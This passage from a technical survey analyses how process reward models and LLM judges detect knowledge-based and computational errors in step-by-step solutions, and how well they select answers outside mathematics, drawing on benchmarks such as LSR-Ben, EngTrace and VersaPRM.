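| Universal-PRM-7B | 19.8% | 29.0% | 73.2% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 19.8% | 26.4% | 78.5% | 66.6% |
| VersaPRM | 21.7% | 12.8% | 76.2% | 84.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 41.6% | 25.7% | 46.5% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.8% | 49.3% | 38.8% | 27.7% |
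| GPT-5.2 | 45.4% | 19.6% | 38.1% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.8% | 31.8% | 43.3% | 59.8% |

Which type of error VersaPRM handles better depends on the measure. It missed slightly more knowledge-based errors, but only because it raised early alarms in 19.6% of the solutions with computational errors, compared with 8.7% of those with knowledge-based errors. It located 21.7% of the knowledge-based errors and 12.8% of the computational ones. This difference in location rates has a 95% range of about 1 to 17 points, so it probably isn't due to chance, though it could be small.

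Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B does worse on knowledge-based errors than on computational errors by both measures, but the gap is 20 points in misses and less than 7 in exact hits. The 95% range for the exact-hit gap runs from 2 points in favor of knowledge-based errors to 15 points in favor of computational errors. The evidence that this PRM is worse at locating knowledge-based errors is therefore weaker than the miss rates suggest.

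DeepSeek-V3.2 was also no better at locating computational errors than knowledge-based ones, finding about half of each. It missed far fewer computational errors, but it raised early alarms in 31.8% of the solutions that contained them.

A verifier scores lower on exact hits when many steps come before the error. The other measure leaves out solutions with early alarms, and those solutions may differ from the rest. But for each of the seven verifiers, the gap has the same direction on both measures, although DeepSeek-V3.2's gap in exact hits is too small to be meaningful.

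### How much of the gap comes from the subject

The gap between the two types is also partly a gap between biology and chemistry. The published percentages and the number of flawed solutions in each subject imply these counts:

| Subject | Knowledge-based errors | Computational errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 83 | 9 |
| Computer science | 54 | 6 |
| Physics | 35 | 33 |
| Chemistry | 24 | 86 |
| Mixed logic | 11 | 0 |
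| Induction | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 207 | 148 |

Biology accounts for 40% of the knowledge-based errors, so a verifier that judges biology poorly will seem poor at catching knowledge-based errors in general, even if its trouble with biology has another cause.

Physics is the best subject for a fair comparison because it alone has similar numbers of knowledge-based and computational errors, but 35 of one type and 33 of the other are too few for a reliable result. If a verifier missed around 60% of each type, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 23 percentage points either way, so even a 20-point gap could be due to chance.

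A rough calculation shows how much of the gap between the two error types the subjects might explain. If a verifier located all types of error equally often within each subject, its hit rate for a type would depend only on the subjects in which that type occurs. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B located, for example, 20.4% of the errors in biology and 27.0% of those in chemistry. Under this assumption, it would exactly locate 26.3% of the knowledge-based errors and 29.9% of the computational ones. The predicted gap is about 4 points, and the actual gap is about 7.

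| Verifier | Actual gap in exact hits (computation minus knowledge) | Gap predicted from the subjects alone |
|---|---|---|
| Universal-PRM-7B | +9 points | +6 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | +7 points | +4 points |
| VersaPRM | −9 points | −3 points |
| Kimi K2 | −16 points | −4 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +1 point | +1 point |

The predicted gap always has the same sign as the actual gap. The subjects could account for half or more of the actual gap for the two PRMs trained on mathematics, but only about a quarter for Kimi K2. Kimi K2's difficulty with computational errors is therefore harder to attribute to chemistry.

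This calculation probably overstates the effect of the subject. The PRM's low hit rate in biology may be due to the many knowledge-based errors there, in which case the type of error causes the difference between subjects. Because the dataset is public, anyone could rerun the verifiers and compare the two types of error within each subject, which would be a better test than either average.

The labels may not be equally reliable for both types either. Annotators can check a multiplication by repeating it, but to label a false belief they have to know the truth themselves. One of three annotators dissented on 30.4% of the flawed biology solutions and 22.7% of the flawed chemistry solutions. If a correct step is wrongly labeled as a knowledge-based error, a verifier that passes it is marked as having missed an error. Annotators may also have confused the types, for instance by recording a misremembered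 constant as a miscalculation, which would make the two types look more alike than they are.

### Does the verifier know the fact?

The usual explanation for PRMs' difficulty with knowledge-based errors is that later steps tend to be consistent with a false premise, such as a wrong molar mass, so a PRM can detect the error only if it has already learned the correct fact.

If this is the explanation, large general models should have their greatest advantage over a mathematics PRM on knowledge-based errors. Two of the critics fit this prediction well. Kimi K2 located twice as many knowledge-based errors as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (41.6% against 19.8%) but about the same share of computational ones (25.7% against 26.4%). GPT-5.2 located even more knowledge-based errors than Kimi K2, but fewer computational ones than the PRM. DeepSeek-V3.2 does not fit, because it located far more errors of both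 types than the PRM did.

VersaPRM's results support the explanation less than they first seem to. VersaPRM was trained on more than mathematics, and it is the only PRM in the table that located knowledge-based errors better than computational ones. But it located only slightly more knowledge-based errors than the mathematics PRMs did, 21.7% against 19.8%. It reverses the usual order mostly because it did poorly on computational errors. The broader training may have weakened its arithmetic without adding much useful knowledge, although VersaPRM also differs from the other PRMs in size and underlying model.

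The explanation also assumes that a verifier can't recognise a false statement unless it could have supplied the true one, which isn't obvious. A student who has forgotten the molar mass of oxygen gas might still feel that 16 looks wrong. If language models were similar, they could catch errors that they would make themselves.

Some evidence points the other way. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding from *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2026) that language models acting as judges agree with experts mainly on questions the models can answer themselves, unless they are given a correct reference. The finding concerns questions rather than individual steps. If it applied to the methane problem, a judge that would itself use 16 g/mol as the molar mass would usually accept a solution that uses 16. A judge would also tend to share the factual errors of a similar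 model that wrote the solution.

#### What judges of computer tasks don't know

Judges of agents that operate ordinary software show the same kind of ignorance. *CUARewardBench* (2025), by the Youtu-Agent Team, contains 272 attempts at tasks in programs such as Chrome, VS Code and the image editor GIMP. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and a judge has to reach the same verdict from screenshots. The team analysed 53 wrong verdicts by GLM-4.5V-106B, its best single judge of whole attempts, and sorted them by cause:

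| Cause of the wrong verdict | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 19 | 35.8% |
| Misreading a screenshot | 16 | 30.2% |
| Mistaking what the agent did | 9 | 17.0% |
| Missing knowledge of the software | 8 | 15.1% |
| Evidence not visible in any screenshot | 1 | 1.9% |

In one of the eight knowledge cases, the task was to enlarge the text on the screen, but the agent magnified the whole screen. The judge accepted this because it lacked the knowledge that the operating system, Ubuntu, has separate settings for text size and magnification. As with the false molar mass, careful study of the screenshots could not have corrected the mistake.

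Missing knowledge was therefore a cause, but not a leading one. With only eight cases, its true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 27%. The verdicts also covered whole attempts, not individual steps. The categories describe why the judge went wrong, whereas the error types in LSR-Ben describe what is wrong with the solution. A judge can miss a knowledge-based error even when it has the relevant knowledge, if it fails to apply it.

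In one of the reasoning cases, an agent had to make the comma the decimal separator and did so. The judge initially classified the setting as correct, but further reasoning led it to reject the attempt.

The team also tested whether training a model to use software makes it better at judging attempts to use software. GUI-OWL is a version of the general model Qwen2.5-VL that was trained further to operate computers. At 7 billion parameters, this training raised accuracy in judging whole attempts from 62.1% to 68.4% with one prompt and from 59.6% to 69.9% with another. At 32 billion parameters, accuracy fell by about 2 points with each prompt. The larger GUI-OWL wrote much shorter reasoning than the model it was built on, and the team suggests that lost reasoning ability outweighed the added knowledge. However, the fall amounts to only five or six attempts and may be chance, so it is safer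 to conclude that the added knowledge clearly helped only the smaller model.

#### When knowing the rule is not enough

EngTrace gives a clearer case of judges missing false statements that they probably had the knowledge to reject. The benchmark consists of 150 engineering problem templates, each a short program that picks a problem's values and computes every intermediate quantity in a reference solution. Since its first release, Gull and colleagues have extended it to models from 2026.

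Most of its checks involve no language model. They compare a solution's final answer and intermediate values with the reference, and they recompute any calculation that a program can extract from the text. To find out which errors these checks miss, the researchers put one error into each of 120 correct solutions. They changed a single digit of an intermediate value in 60 solutions, and in the other 60 they misstated a rule, criterion or formula but left every number unchanged. In the methane problem, a step with a misstated formula might read "mass equals the amount divided by the molar mass, so 2 × 32 = 64 g".

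None of these automatic checks flagged any of the 60 misstated rules, because all the numbers were still right. A comparison with the reference values would catch a false molar mass of 16 g/mol, but it can't catch a false rule that leads to no false number.

Gull and colleagues also gave the altered steps to four language models as judges. A defect counted as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step and passed the original, which it saw separately. No judge labelled more than about a third of the misstated rules as errors. The highest count rises to 33 of 60 if it includes steps that a judge marked as "other" rather than as a definite error.

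A lack of training on the rules is unlikely to be the main reason. The problems are exam-style, and the five best models tested on them scored between 96.9% and 98.8%. Supplying the governing equations in advance to three models clearly improved the answers of only the weakest, gpt-oss-20b. The judges tested on the planted defects were different models, but they included GPT-5, which could very likely have stated most of these textbook rules correctly. The judges more likely relied on the correct numbers and did not check the rule closely.

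A misstated rule of this kind should, if anything, be easier to detect than a natural knowledge-based error, because it conflicts with the calculation beside it. The low catch rate therefore suggests that a verifier needs both the relevant fact and the ability to check the step against it. The judges on M-JudgeBench caught nearly all the inserted errors, but they saw the sound and altered solutions together, which left them much less of this checking to do.

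Neither LSR-Ben nor EngTrace directly separates errors a verifier misses because it lacks the relevant fact from those it misses because it fails to use that fact. A researcher could do so by asking each verifier for the fact, such as a molar mass, before showing it the solution. A verifier that gave the right value but still missed the error would have failed to use its knowledge, and the remaining misses would come from not knowing the fact.

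### Does the verifier do the sum?

A verifier can find a miscalculation from the written solution alone, but it has to redo the calculation. The critics on LSR-Ben normally ran with extended thinking switched off, which may explain some of their misses. They could still work through calculations in their visible answers, because the prompt asked them to review the solution step by step before giving a step number.

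If critics overlook miscalculations because they don't redo them, extended thinking should help most in subjects with many computational errors. The first version of the benchmark reports the scores of seven critics with thinking on and off, which allows a partial test:

| Subject | Share of errors that are computational | Average gain in F1 from thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4.7% | 2.5 points |
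| Computer science | 3.0% | 7.0 points |
| Physics | 18.4% | 10.1 points |
| Chemistry | 46.5% | 10.9 points |

All seven models gained more in chemistry than in biology. Gemini 3 Flash gained 12.7 points in chemistry and 2.5 in biology, and Qwen3-32B gained 17.7 and 2.3. With more thinking, a model can redo a calculation, but if its information about an enzyme is wrong, it may only repeat the mistake. The o1 models showed a similar pattern on MR-Ben, with much larger gains over GPT-4o in mathematics than in biology.

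The gains don't perfectly match each subject's share of computational errors. Computer science has the smallest share of the four subjects but gained 7 points. One possible reason is that following a program line by line resembles calculation, even when annotators record the mistake as a logical error. Physics gained almost as much as chemistry, though its share of computational errors is less than half as large. F1 also rises when a critic stops rejecting correct solutions, so the gains can't all come from finding more errors. Breaking down the thinking results by error type would be a much stronger test.

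DeepSeek-V3.2 is the most interesting exception. With thinking off, it had the lowest miss rate on computational errors of the four leading critics, and thinking raised its F1 in chemistry by only 3.3 points. It may already have been doing the calculations in its visible answer, which would explain both its apparent strength in arithmetic and its small gain from thinking. Measuring the length of its critiques would be a simple way to check this.

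The PRM results fit less well with the idea that a model must redo a calculation to find an error in it. Universal-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B write no calculations before they score a step, yet they located at least as many computational errors as Kimi K2. Their training on very many labelled mathematical steps may let them recognise that "2 × 32 = 62" looks wrong without working it out. This kind of recognition would work better for small products than for long divisions. LSR-Ben doesn't record how difficult the calculations are, so it can't show whether the PRMs mainly catch errors in simple calculations.

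#### Calculation slips in engineering solutions

EngTrace checks how judges handle miscalculations that models made on their own. Three experts labelled every step of 300 solutions by five language models. They found 178 incorrect steps in solutions with correct final answers, and 175 of these were calculation slips. Because only 3 were other kinds of error, the researchers had to plant conceptual errors to study them.

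Calculation slips are also the most common errors in solutions that end in a wrong answer. Experts read 137 such solutions by four models. Calculation errors were the majority for three of the models and the most frequent type for the fourth. Conceptual errors, such as a wrong formula or setup, were rarer on easy problems than on harder ones. This pattern resembles the chemistry problems in LSR-Ben more than the biology ones. In subjects that mostly involve calculation, a verifier's ability to catch slips may matter more than its factual knowledge because slips are much more common.

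Language models did badly at catching these errors. In one design the researchers tried, a program first paired the steps of a solution with those of the reference, and three strong models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged some of the steps it could not pair. Excluding solutions by Llama 3.1 70B, the weakest of the models that wrote solutions, each judge accepted between 90% and 97% of the incorrect steps it saw. Because a program selected these steps, the rates don't carry over to the first-error task.

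Part of the reason may be that judges and experts differ on what counts as an error. A slip that leaves the final answer correct must be very small, cancel out or go unused. A judge might notice that an intermediate value is off in its last digit and decide that it doesn't matter, while the expert would mark the step as wrong. A low catch rate on such slips may therefore reflect both missed arithmetic errors and a difference in strictness.

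A program avoids this ambiguity for the calculations it can read. The arithmetic check in EngTrace recomputes each one from the printed numbers and flags any result that is not correctly rounded. An expert reached a decision on 189 of its flags and confirmed 171. But even together with a language model that examined the remaining steps, the check found only 36% of the flawed steps the experts had marked in solutions with correct answers.

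Gull and colleagues tested the two Qwen2.5-Math PRMs and VersaPRM on the same expert labels. The best of the three scored a random incorrect step lower than a random correct one 82.5% of the time. But in solutions with correct answers, three out of four of the steps it flagged as incorrect were correct.

These two results are compatible because incorrect steps are rare in such solutions. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 steps are wrong, and that a PRM flags half of these along with 3% of the correct steps. It then raises 10 true flags and about 29 false ones, so about three quarters of its flags are false even though it classifies most steps correctly. Changing the threshold did not solve the problem in EngTrace. No threshold tested on held-out solutions made even 80% of the flags in correct-answer solutions true.

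## Whether process scores help choose answers outside mathematics

False flags do less harm when a PRM only has to rank whole solutions. In an answer-selection test, a language model writes several solutions to each question, the PRM chooses one, and researchers count how often the chosen answer is right. The usual baseline is a majority vote, which picks the most frequent answer without using a PRM. The test needs an answer key but no step labels, so researchers can run it in subjects like law and history, where labelled steps are scarce.

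### Turning step scores into a choice

Most of the tests below take a solution's lowest step score as the score of the whole solution. If a PRM gives the five steps of a methane solution 0.97, 0.95, 0.80, 0.92 and 0.96, the solution scores 0.80. Suppose a model writes five solutions:

| Solution | Answer | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 64 g | 0.80 |
| B | 64 g | 0.70 |
| C | 32 g | 0.95 |
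| D | 32 g | 0.20 |
| E | 32 g | 0.20 |

A majority vote chooses the wrong answer, 32 g, by three to two. A weighted majority vote adds up the scores of the solutions that give each answer, so the right answer, 64 g, wins with 0.80 + 0.70 = 1.50 against 0.95 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 1.35. Best-of-N uses only the highest-scoring solution, C, and chooses 32 g.

If a PRM gave every solution the same score, the weighted vote would match the majority vote, but Best-of-N would pick at random and do no better than a single attempt. Best-of-N can therefore do worse than a majority vote even when the PRM's scores carry some information.

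One overrated solution, like C, can make Best-of-N choose a wrong answer. In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) reduce this risk by resampling the candidates many times, recording which answer Best-of-N would choose each time, and taking the most frequent one. Their method improved on ordinary Best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, language model and reward model.

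### Why a good choice is weak evidence of error detection

Solution A might be the methane solution whose two false steps cancel out. A PRM that detected those errors would give it a low score and might fail to select its correct answer, while a PRM that missed them would be credited with a correct selection.

Zhang and colleagues found signs of this when they trained PRMs on step labels from three sources. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and on Best-of-8 selection over seven benchmarks, six of them in mathematics:

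| Source of the step labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated completion | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the PRMs in opposite orders. The selection scores differ by only a point, so the reversal may be chance. But selection barely separates PRMs whose F1 scores are 16 points apart, so it is a poor measure of error detection. All three PRMs also scored below a majority vote, which averaged 66.2%. On the one benchmark that goes beyond mathematics, a set of science and technology questions, they scored 2 to 3 points below the majority vote.

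A PRM can also choose well by judging little more than the final answer. Zhang and colleagues found that four of the PRMs they examined, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually states the answer, and the lowest score largely determines the ranking, so these PRMs worked much like ORMs.

Missed errors and false alarms affect selection differently. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, analyse a verifier that simply accepts or rejects each solution. Let p be the share of sampled solutions that are right, and α the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. If it accepts every right solution, the accuracy of Best-of-N approaches

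p / (p + (1 − p)α)

as N grows. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.2, this limit is 83%, however many solutions the language model writes. If the verifier instead rejects every wrong solution and half of the right ones, accuracy approaches 100%, and 16 samples are enough to reach about 99%.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that accepting wrong solutions limits accuracy, while rejecting right ones only means that more samples are needed. That holds for a verifier that makes only one of these mistakes. If it makes both, rejecting right solutions also lowers the limit on accuracy. In the first example, rejecting half of them would lower the limit from 83% to 71%. More samples can't make up for a PRM that passes most errors in a subject, whether or not it also rejects right solutions.

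### Mathematics PRMs in 14 subjects

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind MR-Ben, ran the broadest test of how well mathematics PRMs select answers in other subjects. In *VersaPRM*, they took up to 150 questions from each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subject categories and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 128 solutions to each question. Their main comparison uses 16 solutions per question and a majority vote that weights each solution by its lowest step score.

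The table shows the accuracy of a plain majority vote and how many points each of two PRMs added to it. Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM was trained only on mathematics, while VersaPRM was trained on solutions in all 14 categories.

| Subject | Majority vote | Gain: Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | Gain: VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +4.80 | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53% | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67% | +2.00 | +7.46 |
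| Engineering | 51.67% | +1.46 | +3.60 |
| Computer science | 55.80% | +0.33 | +2.80 |
| Biology | 75.38% | +0.31 | +4.62 |
| Health | 63.36% | +0.14 | +2.14 |
| Psychology | 61.60% | +0.67 | +2.93 |
| Business | 61.34% | +1.68 | +3.16 |
| Economics | 62.00% | +0.53 | +2.27 |
| Law | 35.93% | +0.35 | +7.93 |
| History | 49.20% | +0.20 | +1.47 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | +0.34 | +4.30 |
| Other | 55.53% | +0.54 | +3.47 |
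| *All except mathematics* | 56.61% | +0.71 | +3.68 |

Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM helped noticeably in physics and chemistry and hardly at all in biology or law, where its gains amount to about half a question each. The other four mathematics PRMs in the comparison did no better over all 14 categories together, and they gained between 0.21 and 1.10 points outside mathematics. (The abstract of the paper credits Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM with 1.3 points in law, but in the tables that gain belongs to Math-Shepherd.)

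Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM gained about three quarters as much as VersaPRM in mathematics, a quarter as much in chemistry, and less than a tenth as much in biology and law. Its small gains in biology and law were not due to a lack of better answers among the 16 solutions, because VersaPRM chose from the same solutions and gained 4.62 points in biology and 7.93 in law.

The figures for single subjects are rough because each subject has at most 150 questions, so even the 4.80 points in mathematics represent only about seven questions. The comparison across all the other subjects combined, 0.71 points against 3.68, is much more reliable because it uses about 1,900 questions.

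The comparison may still be unfair to mathematics PRMs for two reasons. First, a stronger mathematics PRM might choose better in other subjects. Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM was trained on PRM800K and appears to be the PRM from the ProcessBench paper, which averaged 56.5 on that benchmark, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which Sun and colleagues tested on LSR-Ben, scored 78.3. Second, VersaPRM was trained on other MMLU-Pro questions, with solutions by the same Llama model. Familiarity with that model's solutions can't explain VersaPRM's whole lead, because Zeng and colleagues found similar trends with solutions by the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On law solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, VersaPRM still did slightly better than a majority vote and beat Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM.

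Under Best-of-N, the mathematics PRMs did not beat a majority vote outside mathematics, while VersaPRM beat it in every group of subjects. VersaPRM also did better than a mathematics PRM in two kinds of search that use step scores to guide the language model as it generates an answer.

VersaPRM's second-largest gain in answer selection was in chemistry, but on LSR-Ben it located only 12.8% of computational errors, the most common type in chemistry. The solutions in the two tests differ, but VersaPRM seems able to favour right answers in chemistry without finding the miscalculations in wrong ones.

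### Four kinds of verifier under one protocol

VersaPRM's gains may not come from its step scores, since an ORM trained on the same solutions might have chosen answers just as well. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests this with four kinds of verifier, all trained from the same underlying model on the VersaPRM training solutions: discriminative and generative versions of both an ORM and a PRM. The discriminative versions output only scores, and the PRM's score for a solution is its lowest step score. The generative ORM writes a critique of the whole solution, while the generative PRM gives a verdict on each step and stops at the first one it considers wrong. Both end with "yes" or "no" for the whole solution, and their score is the probability of "yes", averaged over ten critiques.

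In mathematics, the results agreed with earlier research. The discriminative PRM chose better answers than the discriminative ORM, and both generative verifiers beat both discriminative ones, with the generative ORM slightly ahead of the generative PRM. The order changed when Lee and colleagues tested the verifiers on the 14 subject categories of MMLU-Pro. The next table shows Best-of-16 accuracy for solutions by five language models. The last column is the share of questions for which at least one of the 16 solutions had the right answer.

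| Writer of the solutions | Majority vote | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM | Any of 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.35% | 61.13% | 60.32% | 65.29% | 59.66% | 83.77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.51% | 67.96% | 68.02% | 70.06% | 67.44% | 84.23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.54% | 64.93% | 64.88% | 69.96% | 64.34% | 85.88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.01% | 61.93% | 61.27% | 64.59% | 62.22% | 73.18% |
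| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.04% | 72.18% | 72.63% | 76.02% | 73.79% | 90.21% |

The two discriminative verifiers are within a point of each other in every row, so step labels brought no visible advantage here. The generative ORM scores highest in every row, 2 to 5 points ahead of the discriminative PRM. Lee and colleagues call it the most robust of the four, and the ranking was the same with a smaller underlying model and with one from a different family. The generative ORM's main drawback is that it takes over 100 times as long per solution as either discriminative verifier.

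They also conclude that the generative PRM "is not competitive", which is too strong for these numbers. It ranks last among the four verifiers on solutions from three of the models, but it beats both discriminative verifiers on solutions from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. Its rank also depends on the number of candidates. With two solutions per question from Llama-3.1-70B, it trails the discriminative PRM by 0.8 points, but with 16 it leads by 1.2.

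Lee and colleagues then tested the same verifiers on three benchmarks not used to train them. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the generative ORM again did best. On MedQA (medicine) and LEXam (law), both generative verifiers clearly beat both discriminative ones. Critiquing each step was therefore more of a disadvantage compared with critiquing the whole solution than compared with writing no critique.

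An ORM also has an advantage in any such test because it is trained to predict whether the final answer is right, which is what the test measures.

### How errors might build up in long solutions

Lee and colleagues suggest that PRMs are weak outside mathematics partly because mistakes in scoring steps accumulate as solutions get longer.

The same effect lowers F1 on benchmarks with longer solutions. If a PRM has an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each correct step, and one flag rejects a solution, a correct solution passes about 75% of the time with 14 steps and 45% of the time with 40. A long correct solution can then rank below a short wrong one because the short one has fewer steps to flag.

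The formal argument concerns scores rather than flags. Let uₜ be the probability that step t is correct, given that all earlier steps are. The probability that the whole solution is correct is the product u₁u₂…u_T, where T is the number of steps, and its logarithm is a sum of T terms. A PRM estimates each term with some error, and these errors add up. Lee and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the logarithm is at least

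(σ² − 2kρ)T.

Here σ² is a lower bound on the average variance of the error per step. The term 2kρ allows for errors that cancel, where k is the maximum number of steps between related errors and ρ limits how strongly they offset each other. If σ² is larger than 2kρ, the bound grows in proportion to the length of the solution. For example, if the errors are independent and a typical step score is off by a factor of 1.1, the product will typically be off by a factor of about 1.4 after 14 steps and 1.8 after 40. The bound is higher for a generative PRM, because sampling its critiques adds random variation to each step.

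For ORMs, the proof gives an upper limit on the error that does not depend on solution length. But this result is close to an assumption, because the proof starts from the premise that the variance of an ORM's error stays bounded however long the solution is. Longer solutions create more chances for an ORM to make errors too, so experiments are needed to test whether its accuracy holds up.

The proof also multiplies the step scores, while the main experiments use the lowest one. The two methods gave nearly the same accuracy, so this matters little in practice. A more important difference is that Best-of-N compares solutions to the same question. If all 16 are long, an error that lowers every score by a similar amount doesn't change the ranking.

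The experiments partly support the argument. When Lee and colleagues grouped solutions by length and had the verifiers judge whether each final answer was right, both PRMs deteriorated considerably more than the ORMs on long solutions. To test selection, they correlated the average number of steps in each subject with the gain over a majority vote. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the discriminative PRM, 0.32 for the discriminative ORM and 0.40 for the generative ORM. With only 14 subjects, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 in either direction to be unlikely to be due to chance. Only the generative PRM's correlation is that strong, and the discriminative PRM shows no sign of choosing worse in subjects with long solutions.

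### Solutions that correct themselves

Long solutions also leave more room for a model to make a mistake and then fix it. A solution to a methane problem might give the molar mass of oxygen gas as 16 g/mol in step 4, correct it to 32 g/mol in step 5 because each molecule has two atoms, and finish with the right answer. PRM training usually treats every step after the first wrong one as wrong, so a PRM would tend to reject this solution.

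To test this, Lee and colleagues used the ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but end in a right answer, which make up 15.3% of the total. PRMs were much worse than ORMs at accepting these solutions. When they replaced the 1.5-billion-parameter underlying model with a 7-billion-parameter one, the ORMs improved and the PRMs got worse, perhaps because the larger PRMs had learned the rule about first errors more thoroughly.

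But a solution can reach the right answer without correcting a wrong step. The mistake may have had no effect on the answer, or a second mistake may have cancelled it, and ProcessBench does not label which of these happened. Zhang and colleagues used the same 521 solutions to test whether PRMs can find errors when the final answer is right. A PRM fails their test if it accepts such a solution, but fails the test by Lee and colleagues if it rejects one. Part of PRMs' apparent weakness in answer selection therefore comes from flagging these errors, which the first-error task rewards.

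Lee and colleagues tested whether the ORMs accepted these solutions by recognising a familiar answer. They replaced the steps before the final one with steps from other solutions, and the ORMs' scores dropped sharply. The ORMs were therefore using the earlier steps in some way, but the drop doesn't establish that they checked those steps for errors. The scores could also have dropped because the substituted steps didn't fit together.

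### Noisy labels and missing long examples

The second explanation is errors in the training labels. Human step labels are expensive in law or medicine, so a language model labelled the steps in the MMLU-Pro training data. Zeng and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the solutions have wrong labels. An ORM avoids this problem because its labels come from the answer key.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes by randomly flipping some of the human labels in PRM800K before training. The discriminative PRM deteriorated quickly as they flipped more labels, while the generative PRM still performed well. Label noise may explain why the discriminative PRM lost its lead over the ORM outside mathematics, but it doesn't directly explain the generative PRM's results. Random flips may also be less harmful than the mistakes of a real labelling model, which could repeatedly get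 the same facts wrong.

For the generative PRM, the researchers blame a side effect of filtering its training data by the labels. The model learns from critiques by another language model, QwQ-32B, and they keep a critique only if its step verdicts match the labels up to the first error. Critiques of longer solutions contain more verdicts, so they are more likely to be discarded. If each verdict independently has a 90% chance of matching its label, a critique of five correct steps has a 59% chance of being kept, and a critique of 14 correct steps has a 23% chance. Critiques used to train the generative ORM only have to match the label for the final answer.

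This filter kept 28.0% of the MMLU-Pro solutions for the generative PRM and 51.1% for the generative ORM. In engineering, it kept only 13.5% for the generative PRM, whose training set therefore contained too few long solutions. Lee and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how many steps the average training solution would have to gain or lose for the lengths to match those in the test set. The distance was 3.1 for the generative PRM and 0.5 for the generative ORM. The generative PRM tended to gain less in subjects with a larger mismatch (correlation −0.63).

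Their own attempted fix casts doubt on this explanation. With a looser filter, 45.5% of the solutions survived and the mismatch fell by about a third, to 2.0, but best-of-16 accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%. Relabelling the steps with a stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave the same half-point gain. If missing long examples were the main problem, removing a third of the mismatch should have helped more, unless the few very long solutions that were still missing matter most. Step-by-step critiques may fail for some other reason in subjects with a large mismatch, such as engineering.

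### ThinkPRM and the case for generative PRMs

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about generative PRMs. Their verifier, ThinkPRM, reasons at length about each step before judging it. They trained it on 1,000 critiques of mathematics solutions, which contain about 8,000 step labels. For comparison, they trained a discriminative PRM from the same underlying model on all of PRM800K's training data, about 712,000 step labels.

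"Process Reward Models That Think" compared ThinkPRM with a discriminative process reward model outside mathematics. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct generated solutions to the 86 physics questions in GPQA-Diamond, and a majority vote weighted by each reward model's scores chose the answers. ThinkPRM led by 8% with 32 solutions per question. On 200 programming problems, it led by 4.5%.

The 8% gap in physics is about seven of 86 questions, so chance could account for much of it. The gap is also this large partly because the discriminative PRM's accuracy dropped substantially at 32 solutions.

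Lee and colleagues based their generative PRM on the ThinkPRM method, so the two designs are related. Several differences between the tests could explain why the conclusions differ.

The discriminative PRMs differed in their training data. The one in the ThinkPRM comparison was trained only on mathematics and then tested on physics and code, while the one in the MMLU-Pro test was trained on the subjects it was tested on. Lee and colleagues' generative PRM also beat the discriminative one on medical and legal benchmarks that were not in the training data. Generative PRMs may therefore do better on unfamiliar material but lose that advantage when a discriminative PRM can train on the subject.

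The number and quality of the candidates may also matter. ThinkPRM had its 8% lead with many solutions from a fairly strong model. In the MMLU-Pro results, the generative PRM also did best against the discriminative one with 16 solutions from the strongest model. A larger pool contains more wrong solutions that a lenient verifier might overrate, so a stricter verifier should do better by comparison as N grows.

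Physics is also close to mathematics, and it was the subject outside mathematics where Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM helped most. Generative PRMs beat discriminative ones in both teams' mathematics tests. The ThinkPRM result is therefore weak evidence about biology or law.

The step labels also differed in quality. For ThinkPRM, Khalifa and colleagues kept only critiques that matched human labels from PRM800K, rather than labels from a language model. They compared this filter with one that checked only the verdict on the final answer. The step-level filter produced a clearly better verifier for mathematics from 65,000 critiques than the answer-level filter did from 128,000. Step labels seem useful when they are reliable, and so far they are reliable mostly in mathematics.

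The result from Khalifa and colleagues favours written critiques over bare scores, as do most of the MMLU-Pro results. But they did not test a generative ORM, so their result does not show whether a critique should judge each step or the whole solution. The only direct comparison outside mathematics, by Lee and colleagues, favours judging the whole solution when the goal is to choose an answer.

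## What changes when the verifier is trained or equipped differently

Changing one thing about a verifier and testing it again can help show why it misses errors outside mathematics. Training on other subjects should help if those subjects are unfamiliar. Longer thinking should help if the verifier has the facts it needs but doesn't apply them, and access to documents should help if it lacks the facts. Most studies change several things at once, so their results often fit more than one explanation.

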